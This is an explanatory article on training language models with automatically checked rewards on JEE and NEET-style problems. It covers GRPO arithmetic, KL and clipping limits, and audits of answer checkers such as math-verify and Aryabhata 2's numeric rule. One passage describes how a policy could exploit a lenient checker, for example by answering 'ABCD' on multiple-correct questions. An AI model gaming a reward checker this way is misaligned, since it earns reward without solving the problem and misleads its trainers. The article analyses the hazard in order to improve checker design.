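# Reinforcement learning on exam-style STEM problems: answer checking, format alignment and checker errors

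## How does a checked answer become a training signal?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model learns by solving problems that a computer program can mark. The model attempts each problem several times, the program compares each final answer with a stored one, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. The main practical difference from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second model learns people's preferences and supplies the reward, is that nobody has to write out solutions or rate responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name RLVR to Tülu 3, a published recipe for the later stages of language-model training. The method spread through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

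Exam questions suit the method well. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a team at PhysicsWallah, an Indian online-teaching company, used it to train a model of the same name for three Indian entrance exams: JEE Main, JEE Advanced and NEET. The team started with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and trained it on the company's own question banks.

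### Questions with short answers

Students take JEE Main to get into engineering colleges, and their results also determine who may take JEE Advanced, the exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. For 2026, the National Testing Agency's *Information Bulletin* (2025) specifies 25 questions each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In each subject, 20 questions are multiple-choice and five require a number, which the candidate rounds to the nearest integer and types on an on-screen keypad. A right answer earns four marks, a wrong answer loses one, and a blank scores zero.

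JEE Advanced is more varied. The mathematics part of Paper 2 of JEE (Advanced) (2026) has four questions with a single correct option, five with one or more correct options, and nine with numerical answers. The multiple-correct questions carry partial marks. If the key is A, B and D, a candidate who chooses only A and B gets two marks out of four, and one who adds the wrong option C loses a mark. Candidates truncate or round numerical answers to two decimal places. The provisional key often gives a range, such as 0.74 to 0.76 or 2.4 to 2.6, but for a counting problem it gives exactly 1,860. Rules also differ between papers, and a section of JEE (Advanced) (2024) took only integers. A solver who arrives at 0.75 should therefore type 0.75 in the 2026 JEE Advanced paper and 1 in JEE Main. The reference answer (the answer the dataset stores as correct) is of limited use without its rounding rule.

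NEET, the entrance test for medical degrees, has a simpler format. All 180 questions are compulsory, and each has four options with one correct answer (Paul, 2026, *NEET 2026 on May 3, Check exam pattern for MBBS entrance test*). Biology accounts for 90 of them (The Free Press Journal, 2026, *NEET UG 2026 Re-Exam*). Aryabhata 2's question bank has categories for physics, chemistry, mathematics and general reasoning but none for biology, so its training is mainly relevant to the other 90 questions.

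Assertion-reasoning and matching questions are easier to grade than they look, because the answer is usually a letter. An assertion-reasoning question gives two statements, and its options list the possible verdicts, such as both true with the second explaining the first, both true but unconnected, or only one true. A matching question gives two lists to pair up, and each option is one complete pairing. The Aryabhata 2 reward rules cover both formats, and Careers360, an Indian education portal, includes match-the-list questions among the types in JEE Advanced 2026.

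Each of these questions ends in a letter, a set of letters or a number, however long the working, so a program can compare the answer with the reference almost instantly. It could not do this for an essay. But the program ignores the working, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and blind guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time. Whether rewarding a lucky guess is a mistake depends on what the designer meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that a designer who wants valid reasoning has to count a right answer reached through faulty steps as a wrong acceptance. Most work in the field checks only whether the final answer is correct.

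### One training step

In one numerical question from the 2026 JEE Advanced paper, candidates must find cot α, where α is the area of the region shared by two ellipses. The area is 2 arctan(1/2), so the answer is exactly 3/4.

To train on this question, the policy, which is the language model under training, first generates a group of eight complete attempts, or rollouts. It samples each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. A program then extracts the final answer of each rollout from an agreed place, such as inside a box or after the marker that closes the reasoning. The checker, which most of the literature calls a verifier, compares this answer with the reference answer and returns a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Suppose that three of the eight rollouts reach 3/4.

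The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts the rewards into advantages. In a group of G rollouts, rollout i with reward r_i receives

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean here is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each right rollout gets 0.625 / 0.484, about +1.29. Each wrong one gets −0.375 / 0.484, about −0.77.

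In the last part of the step, the program adjusts the policy's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each successive token, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout. Training therefore reinforces a false start in a correct rollout along with the steps that corrected it, and it discourages a good opening in a rollout that went wrong in the last line. The useful steps are separated from the useless ones only over many rollouts.

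Subtracting the group average penalizes answers marked wrong, as negative marking does in an exam. A reward of 0 is below the average of any group that contains a success, so it becomes a negative advantage. JEE Main's +4 and −1 would produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, apart from the effect of ε, because the formula cancels any shift or stretch of the scale.

The same subtraction explains why some groups have no effect. If all eight rollouts are right, the mean is 1, every difference from it is 0, and so is every advantage. Eight wrong rollouts also give advantages of 0. In both cases the computer has generated eight long solutions without changing the weights. This happens often when a problem is very easy or very hard for the policy. A policy that solves a problem nine times in ten will get all eight right with probability 0.9⁸, about 43%, and one that solves it one time in ten will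 get all eight wrong just as often. If the policy solves the problem half the time, the chance that all eight rollouts get the same result is below 1%. Gupta and Joshi note that a GRPO variant named DAPO discards such groups, while Rastogi and colleagues exclude from most of their training any problems that the base model always solves.

Division by the standard deviation is a more debatable part of the formula. A variant known as Dr. GRPO leaves it out, together with a correction for response length, and Aryabhata 2's training also subtracts the mean without dividing. For a group of eight the difference looks like this:

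| Right rollouts out of 8 | With division: right / wrong | Without division: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 3 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.625 / −0.375 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.500 / −0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |

The division increases the relative weight of very hard and very easy problems in the update. Measured by the summed sizes of all eight advantages, a group with a single success has about 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under the original formula, and about 44% without the division. The change in overall scale matters little, since a different learning rate can make up for it.

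### Limits on how far the policy moves

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so a training program may take several small update steps on the same batch of rollouts. By the later steps, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated them. Ratio clipping keeps this difference small. For each token, the program divides the probability under the current policy by the probability at the time of sampling. Once this ratio leaves a set range, say 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that the advantage favours, the token no longer contributes to the update. For example, suppose a token in a correct rollout had probability 0.10 at the time of sampling. Once its probability passes 0.12, that rollout stops pushing it higher. Rastogi and colleagues use a range that is not symmetric around 1. Training programs usually do this to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

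Clipping acts within a batch. A KL penalty acts over the whole run, by charging the policy for its distance from a fixed reference model, normally the model as it was before training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, define as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^0(a)}$$

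with π(a) for the policy's probability of giving response a and π⁰(a) for the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree. If training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π⁰(a) · exp(r(a)/β), where r(a) is the reward for that response.

For rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty lets the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of at most exp(1/β). On the ellipse question the odds start at 3 to 5. With β = 1 the share of right answers can rise from 37.5% to at most 62%, however long training lasts, whereas β = 0.1 allows more than 99.9%. A strong penalty therefore limits accuracy when the checker is sound. It also offers some protection if the checker is faulty, because the same limit applies to wrong answers that the checker accepts. Rastogi and colleagues trained without the penalty because the policy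 and a reference model together exceeded the memory of their two H100 processors.

### Errors in the checker

A checker can make two kinds of error. One is a false negative, where it rejects a right answer. If the dataset stores 0.75 for the ellipse question and the checker compares answers character by character, a rollout that ends in 3/4 gets no reward.

A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. A physics question in the same JEE Advanced paper asks for the diameter of a wire from screw-gauge readings, and the provisional key is exactly 1,915 micrometres. One division corresponds to 5 micrometres, so a solver who misreads the scale by one division may answer 1,920. A checker that allows a 1% deviation, as Aryabhata 2's does for numbers, would reward this wrong answer.

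Researchers summarise a checker's reliability with recall, the share of right answers it accepts, and precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Precision depends on how often the policy is right as well as on the checker, so precision measured on easy problems is a poor guide to precision on hard ones. For example, a checker might accept 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. If the policy is right in 600 of 1,000 rollouts, the checker accepts 540 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for a precision of 98.5%. On harder problems, where the policy is right in only 100 of 1,000 rollouts, the same checker accepts 90 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Its recall is still 90%, but its precision falls to 83%.

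It matters both how often a checker errs and whether its errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi take this distinction between random and patterned errors from an earlier controlled study. An error is random if its probability may depend on whether the answer is right, but not on anything else about the problem or the response. For example, a grading server makes random errors if it loses one request in a hundred, regardless of content, and records a 0 each time. A right answer will occasionally get a 0, but the way it is written does not affect the chance of this.

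A systematic error recurs because it is tied to some property of the response or the problem. For example, a checker for multiple-correct questions might test only whether every letter of the key appears in the answer. When the key is A, B and C, it would always accept "ABCD". In the exam, that answer loses a mark. In training, it would get full reward on every question of this type without any physics or mathematics, and the update would make it steadily more common. Rejecting 3/4 when the key is 0.75 is also systematic, but the effect is probably milder because the policy can learn to write decimals. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

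The advantage formula gives some checker errors a disproportionate effect on training. When all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and the checker rejects them all, the group has no effect. If the checker mistakenly accepts one, that rollout receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct rollout would, and the other seven receive −0.38. If all eight are right and the checker rejects one, the rejected rollout receives −2.65. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages of the misjudged rollouts shrink to +0.875 and −0.875 but keep their signs. These errors do harm on problems that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves, where a perfect checker would usually have left the weights unchanged.

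## How does a program decide that an answer is right, and how often does it err?

Most checkers extract the final answer from the response, remove formatting differences between it and the reference answer, and then compare the two using one or more rules, usually starting with the one that takes the least compute.

Suppose a rollout on the ellipse question ends with the boxed answer `\dfrac{3}{4}` and a full stop, while the dataset stores 0.75. `\dfrac` is the command for a large fraction in LaTeX, the markup language in which models and question banks usually write mathematics. The program first has to extract the contents of the box without the full stop. It may then replace `\dfrac` with the ordinary `\frac`, since the two differ only in printed size. Comparing `\frac{3}{4}` with `0.75` character by character fails, but a numeric comparison succeeds if the program can evaluate the fraction,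 and a symbolic comparison succeeds because 3/4 − 0.75 simplifies to zero. The rollout receives no reward if the extraction fails or if every comparison fails.

### Finding the answer

Programs usually extract an answer by searching for patterns. Aryabhata 2's reward uses the open-source library math-verify to compare answers symbolically. According to the library's documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the program tries patterns in order, from the most specific answer formats to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, the program starts with the last match and keeps the first one it can convert into a mathematical expression. Hugging Face advises users to have the model box its answer and to give boxed answers priority.

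Single-letter answers are hard to extract from running text because a search for A, B, C or D also matches the first word of "A particle moves along the x-axis". Hugging Face therefore advises against combining letter extraction with the other modes.

The way a checker extracts answers can change the score substantially. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports three scores for the same 4,000 responses, eight from the open model Qwen3-8B to each of 500 mathematics problems. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned in training to box its answers, and it often wrote only the box. A checker that looked only for the "Answer:" line accepted 18.55% of the responses. One that used the same string comparison but fell back on the box accepted 78.15%, and math-verify accepted 96.35%. The first increase, about 60 points, comes from extraction.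 The remaining 18 points come mainly from recognising equivalent expressions, although some may come from extraction, because math-verify also extracts answers in its own way.

The same weakness once distorted a public ranking, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which looked for one fixed closing sentence and gave no credit to right answers that a model introduced in other words. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems with its new library. The average model gained 61 solved problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models usually box their answers and the old program could not read the box.

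Training can also change how a policy writes its answers, and with it the checker's error rate. In the Qwen3-8B work, math-verify accepted 96.35% of 4,000 responses before the model was trained to write shorter solutions and 93.00% afterward. A second search, for plain "Answer:" lines, recovered 129 responses, or 3.2 points, so almost the whole drop was due to failures to extract the answer. The trained model was following the prompt more closely and had often stopped using the box.

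### Comparing the answers

Before comparing answers, the program normalises them by stripping out whatever its author considered irrelevant. math-verify turns 10 cm into 10 and 10% into 0.1, and it can repair malformed LaTeX. Hugging Face recommends switching the repairs off when computing rewards, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX.

Normalisation can also remove real differences between answers. A checker that strips units treats 10 cm and 10 m as the same answer, which is a serious flaw in physics. A comparison rule in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, part of a training framework, causes a similar problem by also accepting the reference answer multiplied or divided by 100. This lets 0.5 match 50%, but it makes the rule accept 0.05 and 500 when the reference answer is 5.

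If the normalised strings are identical, the answer is almost certainly right. The program can still err when it ignores a distinction that matters. For instance, Aryabhata 2's string rule ignores capitalisation, so it would treat Co (cobalt) and CO (carbon monoxide) as the same answer.

Numeric comparison deals with pairs such as 1/3 and 0.333333. It needs a tolerance, because a rounded number rarely equals the exact one.

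For symbolic comparison, math-verify converts both answers into expressions in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It checks whether the two have the same structure, as a + b and b + a do. For numeric expressions, it also checks whether the values agree to a set precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero. Symbolic comparison can match √8 with 2√2, or (x − 1)² with x² − 2x + 1, pairs that the string comparison in the Qwen3-8B test failed to match. math-verify compares finite sets and matrices element by element.

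Math-verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but it rejects the inequality when the reference answer is the interval. This asymmetry is deliberate, because many questions ask for the solution to an inequality, and a policy might otherwise collect the reward by copying the question.

No program can reliably compare every pair of formulas. The mathematician Daniel Richardson proved in 1969 that some questions about elementary functions are undecidable, including whether an arbitrary expression is zero everywhere. *Reliability of Checking an Answer Given by a Mathematical Expression* (2016) concludes that teaching software cannot guarantee correct checking of formulas that people type in freely, and proposes evaluating both formulas at randomly chosen points. If the software tests up to ten points between 10 and 20, a wrong formula would have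 to match the right one at 4 million or more points to have even a one-in-100,000 chance of passing. Exam answers are rarely complicated enough for Richardson's theorem to matter, but simplifying them can take a long time, and math-verify stops after a time limit.

Two teams could run the same training code and reward different answers because they have different software installed. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers a reward program for the MATH dataset that compares answers symbolically if the math-verify package is installed and as plain strings if it isn't.

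### Aryabhata 2's accuracy reward

Rastogi and colleagues arrange these comparisons in a cascade. The program first compares the strings, ignoring capitals and any spaces at the ends. If they differ, it removes LaTeX wrappers, converts scientific notation and compares the numbers. If that fails too, it calls math-verify, with a further numeric check as a fallback. The first match settles the matter, and the rules vary with the type of question:

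| Question type | Comparison | Possible accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | Strings, with and without LaTeX | 0 or 1 |
| Numerical, fill-in, type-in | Strings, then numbers, then symbols | 0 or 1 |
| Single correct option | Option label, then option text | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Multiple correct options, assertion-reasoning, matching lists | Option labels | 0 or 1 |

A cascade accepts an answer if any of its rules finds a match, so adding a rule can only make it more lenient. A later rule may accept a right answer that earlier rules missed, but it cannot reject a wrong answer they accepted. For multiple-correct questions, the published rules do not include partial marks like those in JEE Advanced, so a rollout that finds only two of three correct options apparently gets no credit.

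The reward of 0.5 is for a common slip, in which a rollout solves the problem but doesn't name the option. For example, it might end in "12 m/s" when the key is B and option B reads "12 m/s". The effect of this half credit depends on the rest of the group, because Aryabhata 2 calculates advantages by subtracting the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group have full marks for format. If one gives the option text and the other seven are wrong, the average is 0.0625 and the text answer gets an advantage of +0.4375. If the other seven name the right letter, the average is 0.9375 and the same text answer gets −0.4375. The half credit therefore encourages the policy to give the right value when most of its attempts fail, and to give the letter once most of them succeed.

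Rastogi and colleagues report that these rules cover almost all cases in practice, but they give no error rate. They used only the rules during training. When they evaluated the finished model, they also used a language model, called a model judge, to check answers that all the rules had rejected. A right answer in unusual notation could therefore count towards the published exam scores but earn nothing in training.

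### What the numeric rule accepts

With a for the policy's number and b for the reference answer, Aryabhata 2's numeric rule accepts an answer when

$$|a-b| \le \max(0.01\cdot\max(|a|,|b|),\; 0.01)$$

The allowed difference is 1% of the larger number or 0.01, whichever is greater. In effect, the 1% applies when the larger number is above 1, and the fixed 0.01 applies below that. Rastogi and colleagues print only the formula. Solving it for a gives these ranges, which are not in their paper:

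| Reference answer | Accepted answers | Largest accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,860 | 1,841.4 to 1,878.8 | about 1% |
| 250 | 247.5 to 252.5 | about 1% |
| 2.5 | 2.475 to 2.525 | about 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 20% |
| 0.000032 | −0.009968 to 0.010032 | 31,250% |

With a 1% tolerance, the rule accepts 248 when the key is 250. In a physics problem, that difference may be harmless rounding, and 1% is sometimes too strict. A solver who takes the acceleration of gravity as 9.8 m/s² when the key uses 10 may get 245, which the rule rejects. For one question, the JEE Advanced key accepts answers from 2.4 to 2.6. If the dataset stored this range as 2.5, the rule would reject 2.42, which earns full marks in the exam.

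Counting problems have exact whole-number answers, so they need no tolerance for rounding. For the JEE Advanced problem with a key of 1,860, the rule accepts every whole number from 1,842 to 1,878, including 36 wrong answers.

The fixed minimum tolerance of 0.01 is a bigger problem. When the reference answer is 0.000032, the rule accepts 0.001, which is about 31 times as large. It accepts 0 for any reference answer with an absolute value of 0.01 or less, and if that value is 0.005 or less, it also accepts the right number with the wrong sign.

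Such small numbers are common in chemistry and physics because the standard units are much larger than many of the quantities in exam questions. A solution with a pH of 4.5 contains about 0.000032 moles of hydrogen ions per litre. The dissociation constant of acetic acid is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, the wavelength of green light is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ metres, and the magnitude of an electron's charge is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Aryabhata 2's numeric rule would accept any of these values in place of any other.

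How often this matters depends on how the questions are worded. JEE Main accepts only whole numbers as typed answers, so a question about that solution has to ask for, say, the x in x × 10⁻⁶ moles per litre. The reference answer is then 32, and the floor has no effect. Other banks of fill-in questions need not follow this convention. Rastogi and colleagues do not report what share of their reference answers is below 0.01, so how much the problem affected their training is unknown.

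An absolute floor on the tolerance is useful when the reference answer is 0, because a purely relative tolerance would reject a computed result of 0.0000001. But the floor can be limited to that case. The grading program in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) allows an error of 5% of the reference answer and uses an absolute limit only when the reference answer is 0. This rule is looser for ordinary numbers, accepting 240 for 250, but for 0.000032 it accepts only values from 0.0000304 to 0.0000336.

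The width of a tolerance can also be based on measurement. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical-physics calculations, took 300 problems of each kind and difficulty level and changed the decimal inputs at random by up to 0.05%. It repeated this 20 times per problem and recorded the largest change in the answer. It then chose the tightest tolerance, from 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, that covered this change for 99% of the problems, plus the final rounding. Next, it computed the wrong answers that 97 typical mistakes would produce. Whether the grader caught a mistake depended on its size relative to the tolerance, because any tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding also hides mistakes of a similar size. In one kind of radiation-beam calibration, the grader never caught the omission of either of two small correction factors.

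### An audit with rewritten answers

Measuring how often a checker rejects right answers normally requires someone to label responses. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting the reference answers. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers, 2,990 from three published mathematics datasets and 2,000 synthetic ones in standard forms. Many of the rewrites preserve the meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction as a decimal, so a checker makes an error if it rejects one when comparing it with the original. Other rewrites change the meaning, and accepting one of those is a false positive.

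The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Two were settings of math-verify, one that looks for LaTeX and one that looks for plain expressions such as 1/2. Xin also tested a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project and a cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison. The cascade resembles Aryabhata 2's checker in design, but its numeric tolerance is only 0.01%. The main results cover equivalent rewrites of the kinds that each checker claims to handle:

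| Checker | Equivalent rewrites | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| String, numeric and symbolic cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The last two columns separate rejections of equivalent answers from cases where the program crashed or could not parse the input, which a single error rate would combine. All the cascade's failures were crashes or parsing failures, including those on 2,062 unreduced fractions and 634 sets. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, and all its failures were rejections.

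In training, a right answer would usually go unrewarded whether the checker crashed, timed out or mistakenly rejected it. A program can detect a crash or a timeout and pass the response to another checker, but it cannot distinguish a mistaken rejection from the rejection of a wrong answer. Counting crashes as rejections would also distort the measurement of false positives, because a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have correctly rejected them all.

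Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 5,846 (93.0%) of math-verify's rejections in the LaTeX setting and 7,852 (74.1%) in the plain-expression setting. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop or line break followed.

These percentages depend heavily on the mix of rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation changes make up about half of the rewrites (15,704 of 31,266), and Xin's figures imply that the LaTeX setting accepts about 97% of the others. Xin acknowledges that real responses do not contain the rewrites in equal proportions, so 79.9% is a poor estimate of how many right answers math-verify would accept in training. The ranking is also sensitive to which answers are rewritten. For the 2,990 answers from published datasets, the cascade accepts 88.3% of rewrites, the string normaliser 87.8%, the LaTeX setting 84.1% and the plain-expression setting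 57.5%.

Configuration still makes a large difference. The two math-verify settings gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of 31,266 equivalent pairs. Xin's breakdown by type implies that nearly half of those disagreements involve rewrites that the plain-expression setting is not meant to handle, so part of the figure comes from using that setting on the wrong kind of answer. Xin also labels the LaTeX setting as the library's default, but Hugging Face documents the default as both extractors together and recommends that pair for model output. The audit is therefore weaker evidence about math-verify run as Hugging Face recommends than about what can happen when a team picks one extractor without testing it.

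For science exams, scientific notation matters more than stray full stops. Xin reports it separately because some of the checkers are not described as supporting it. The LaTeX setting accepted all 326 answers in scientific notation, the plain-expression setting and the string normaliser accepted none, and the cascade returned no verdict on any. Aryabhata 2's checker converts scientific notation before it compares numbers, which should prevent this failure.

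Xin also tested wrong answers that differed from the reference answer by one. The cascade accepted 206 of 1,287 (16.0%), exactly those with reference answers of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers. The cause is the cascade's tolerance, since a difference of 1 is only 0.01% of 10,000. By the same arithmetic, Aryabhata 2's 1% tolerance lets off-by-one answers through when the reference answer is about 100 or more, and many exam answers are that large.

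### Tests on real responses

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested checkers on answers written by models. They collected 8,000 responses from four models, 2,000 for each of four mathematics datasets, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each as right or wrong against the reference answer. To test the labels, two people judged 1,000 examples, including 200 from a general-science dataset. Their judgments agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

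Huang and colleagues then compared three rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives recall, and the denominator in each cell is the number of responses that GPT-4o had labelled right:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
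| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| math-verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Huang and colleagues highlight an average recall of 86%, but that figure is only for VERL's checker, which relies mainly on string matching. The other two checkers can interpret LaTeX and miss about half as many right answers. Among the mathematics datasets, all three do worst on Skywork-OR1, which is harder. They do much worse on general science.

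Precision was far higher. In mathematics, at least 98.8% of the answers that each checker accepted were right, with the lowest figure for math-verify on Skywork-OR1. In general science, 98% to 100% were right. But precision depends on how often the model is right. If 80% of the Skywork-OR1 responses were right, math-verify's precision and recall would imply that it accepted about 4% of the wrong ones. These results don't show how reliable Aryabhata 2's checker is, because none of the three checkers tested uses its numeric rule.

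Fixed rules can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference. In one rejected case, the reference answer was C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model had written the same quantity as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. In another, the reference answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°. These are equal if the question asks for an angle, but a checker cannot determine that from the answers alone.

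Recall is also lower for stronger models. Math-verify's recall averaged 0.92 for the two reasoning models in the study and was clearly higher for the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving more of the hard problems, which tend to have complicated answers that the rules misjudge. The same may happen within a training run, as the policy starts to solve problems whose answers the checker cannot recognise. This is an extrapolation, because the study compared different models and did not follow one policy as it improved.

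Complicated answers are a weak point for math-verify. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a dataset whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. They gathered 168 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer matched, and had people judge them. o3 was right in 158 cases and math-verify in ten. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it doesn't give math-verify's overall error rate. Exam questions should be easier to check, because most of their answers are a letter or a single number. For the same reason, Aryabhata 2's checker probably recognises a far larger share of right answers than the 35% to 58% found for general science, but nobody has published a measurement.

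Figures from other studies have different denominators, so they can look inconsistent with these. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which is in line with the recall Huang and colleagues report. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were actually right. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so it can be high even when the checker rejects only a small share of right answers, if the model gives few wrong ones.

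A checker's failures also tend to cluster within a group of rollouts on the same problem. Gupta and Joshi report an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts, where 0 means that failures are independent and 1 means that the checker fails on all of a problem's rollouts or none. The problem's difficulty, which its rollouts share, may partly explain this. Clustering makes sense for rule-based checkers because rollouts on the same problem often write the answer in the same form. If the checker cannot read that form, it may reject all eight correct answers, and the group then has no effect on training.

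## What must be checked when the answer is a physical quantity, a formula or a molecule?

A physics question may ask for the speed of a car and the time it takes to stop. The answer is then two rounded numbers with different units. If the question gives the masses and forces as letters, the answer is two formulas. A checker has to handle units, rounding, multiple parts and symbols separately, because each can cause it to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

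### Units and rounding

A checker that strips units can treat different quantities as equal, while one that compares units as text rejects 72 km/h when the reference answer is 20 m/s, which is the same speed. A better checker converts both answers to base units, checks that their dimensions agree (here, length divided by time) and then compares the numbers. This still misses some errors because different quantities can have the same dimensions. Energy and torque do, for instance, so the checker cannot distinguish a joule from a newton-metre.

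Developers can also keep units out of the comparison. *P1* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of physics models that Shanghai AI Laboratory trained on olympiad problems. The dataset stores the unit of each reference answer in a separate field, and the prompt tells the policy to leave units out of the answer box. This works well if the question names the unit. If it doesn't, and the reference answer is 20 m/s, a checker that reads only the box gives no reward to a policy that works in km/h and boxes 72, but gives full reward to one that boxes 20 and writes "km/h" beside the box.

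The choice of unit also changes how strict a tolerance is. Aryabhata 2 uses a minimum tolerance of 0.01. If the dataset stores a length of 0.5 mm in millimetres, the rule accepts 0.49 to 0.51 mm. If the dataset stores it in metres, the rule accepts anything up to 0.0105 m, which is 21 times the correct length. A purely relative tolerance avoids this problem but still depends on the unit for temperatures, because the Celsius and Kelvin scales have different zeros. A 1% tolerance is about 3 degrees for 300 K but about a quarter of a degree for 27 °C, which is practically the same temperature.

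Rounding in the middle of a calculation can produce errors larger than any reasonable tolerance. If a solver rounds 98.4 to 98 and then subtracts it from 100, the result is 2 instead of 1.6, an error of 25%. A teacher might give most of the marks for the method, but a checker that compares only the final number awards no credit.

### Answers in several parts

P1's reward for a problem with N sub-answers is the share of them that are right:

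$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

where r_i is 1 if sub-answer i matches its reference and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt asks for each sub-answer in its own box, in order. The 5,065 training problems have 6,911 answers between them, so at most 36% of the problems can have more than one. For the rest, the reward is simply 0 or 1.

Giving credit for each part matters most when no rollout solves the whole problem. Suppose a problem has three parts, and in a group of eight rollouts, three get two parts right and five get one. With an all-or-nothing reward, every rollout receives 0 and the group has no effect. P1 instead rewards the fraction of parts answered correctly, which averages 11/24 in this group. It subtracts that average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the three better rollouts each receive an advantage of about +0.21 and the other five receive −0.125. A part that every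 rollout gets right adds the same amount to each reward, so it cancels out when the average is subtracted.

*P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward for a later family of models that can also read diagrams, but divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages become +1.29 and −0.77, the same as for a group with three complete solutions and five failures. The division therefore removes the difference between solving two parts out of three and solving the whole problem.

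The reward is still stricter than olympiad marking. When a later part depends on an earlier one, one mistake can make both final answers wrong, even if the later calculation is otherwise correct. When Chen and colleagues tested the trained models, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also give marks for correct intermediate steps, so some responses could earn marks in the test that they would not have earned in training.

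### Formulas

Symbolic comparison can handle reordered and factored formulas, but two physics formulas may be equal only because of what their symbols mean. If the reference answer is √(2gh), a policy might write √(2GMh)/R, which is the same speed because g = GM/R² at a planet's surface. In a problem about oscillations, ω and 2πf are the same quantity. An algebra program cannot match these pairs unless someone supplies the definitions. The SymPy library also leaves √(m²) as it is unless the program declares m to be positive, while a physicist would assume that a mass is positive.

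Approximations also cause mismatches. In many small-angle problems, sin θ and θ are interchangeable, but their difference does not simplify to zero. Question writers can prevent some of these mismatches by specifying which symbols and approximations to use.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed a hybrid checker that combined rules based on SymPy and math-verify with a model judge for answers that were difficult to check with rules. The judge, an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, received the problem, the extracted answer and the reference answer. They ended up using the judge only to measure progress on validation problems and trained with the rules alone.

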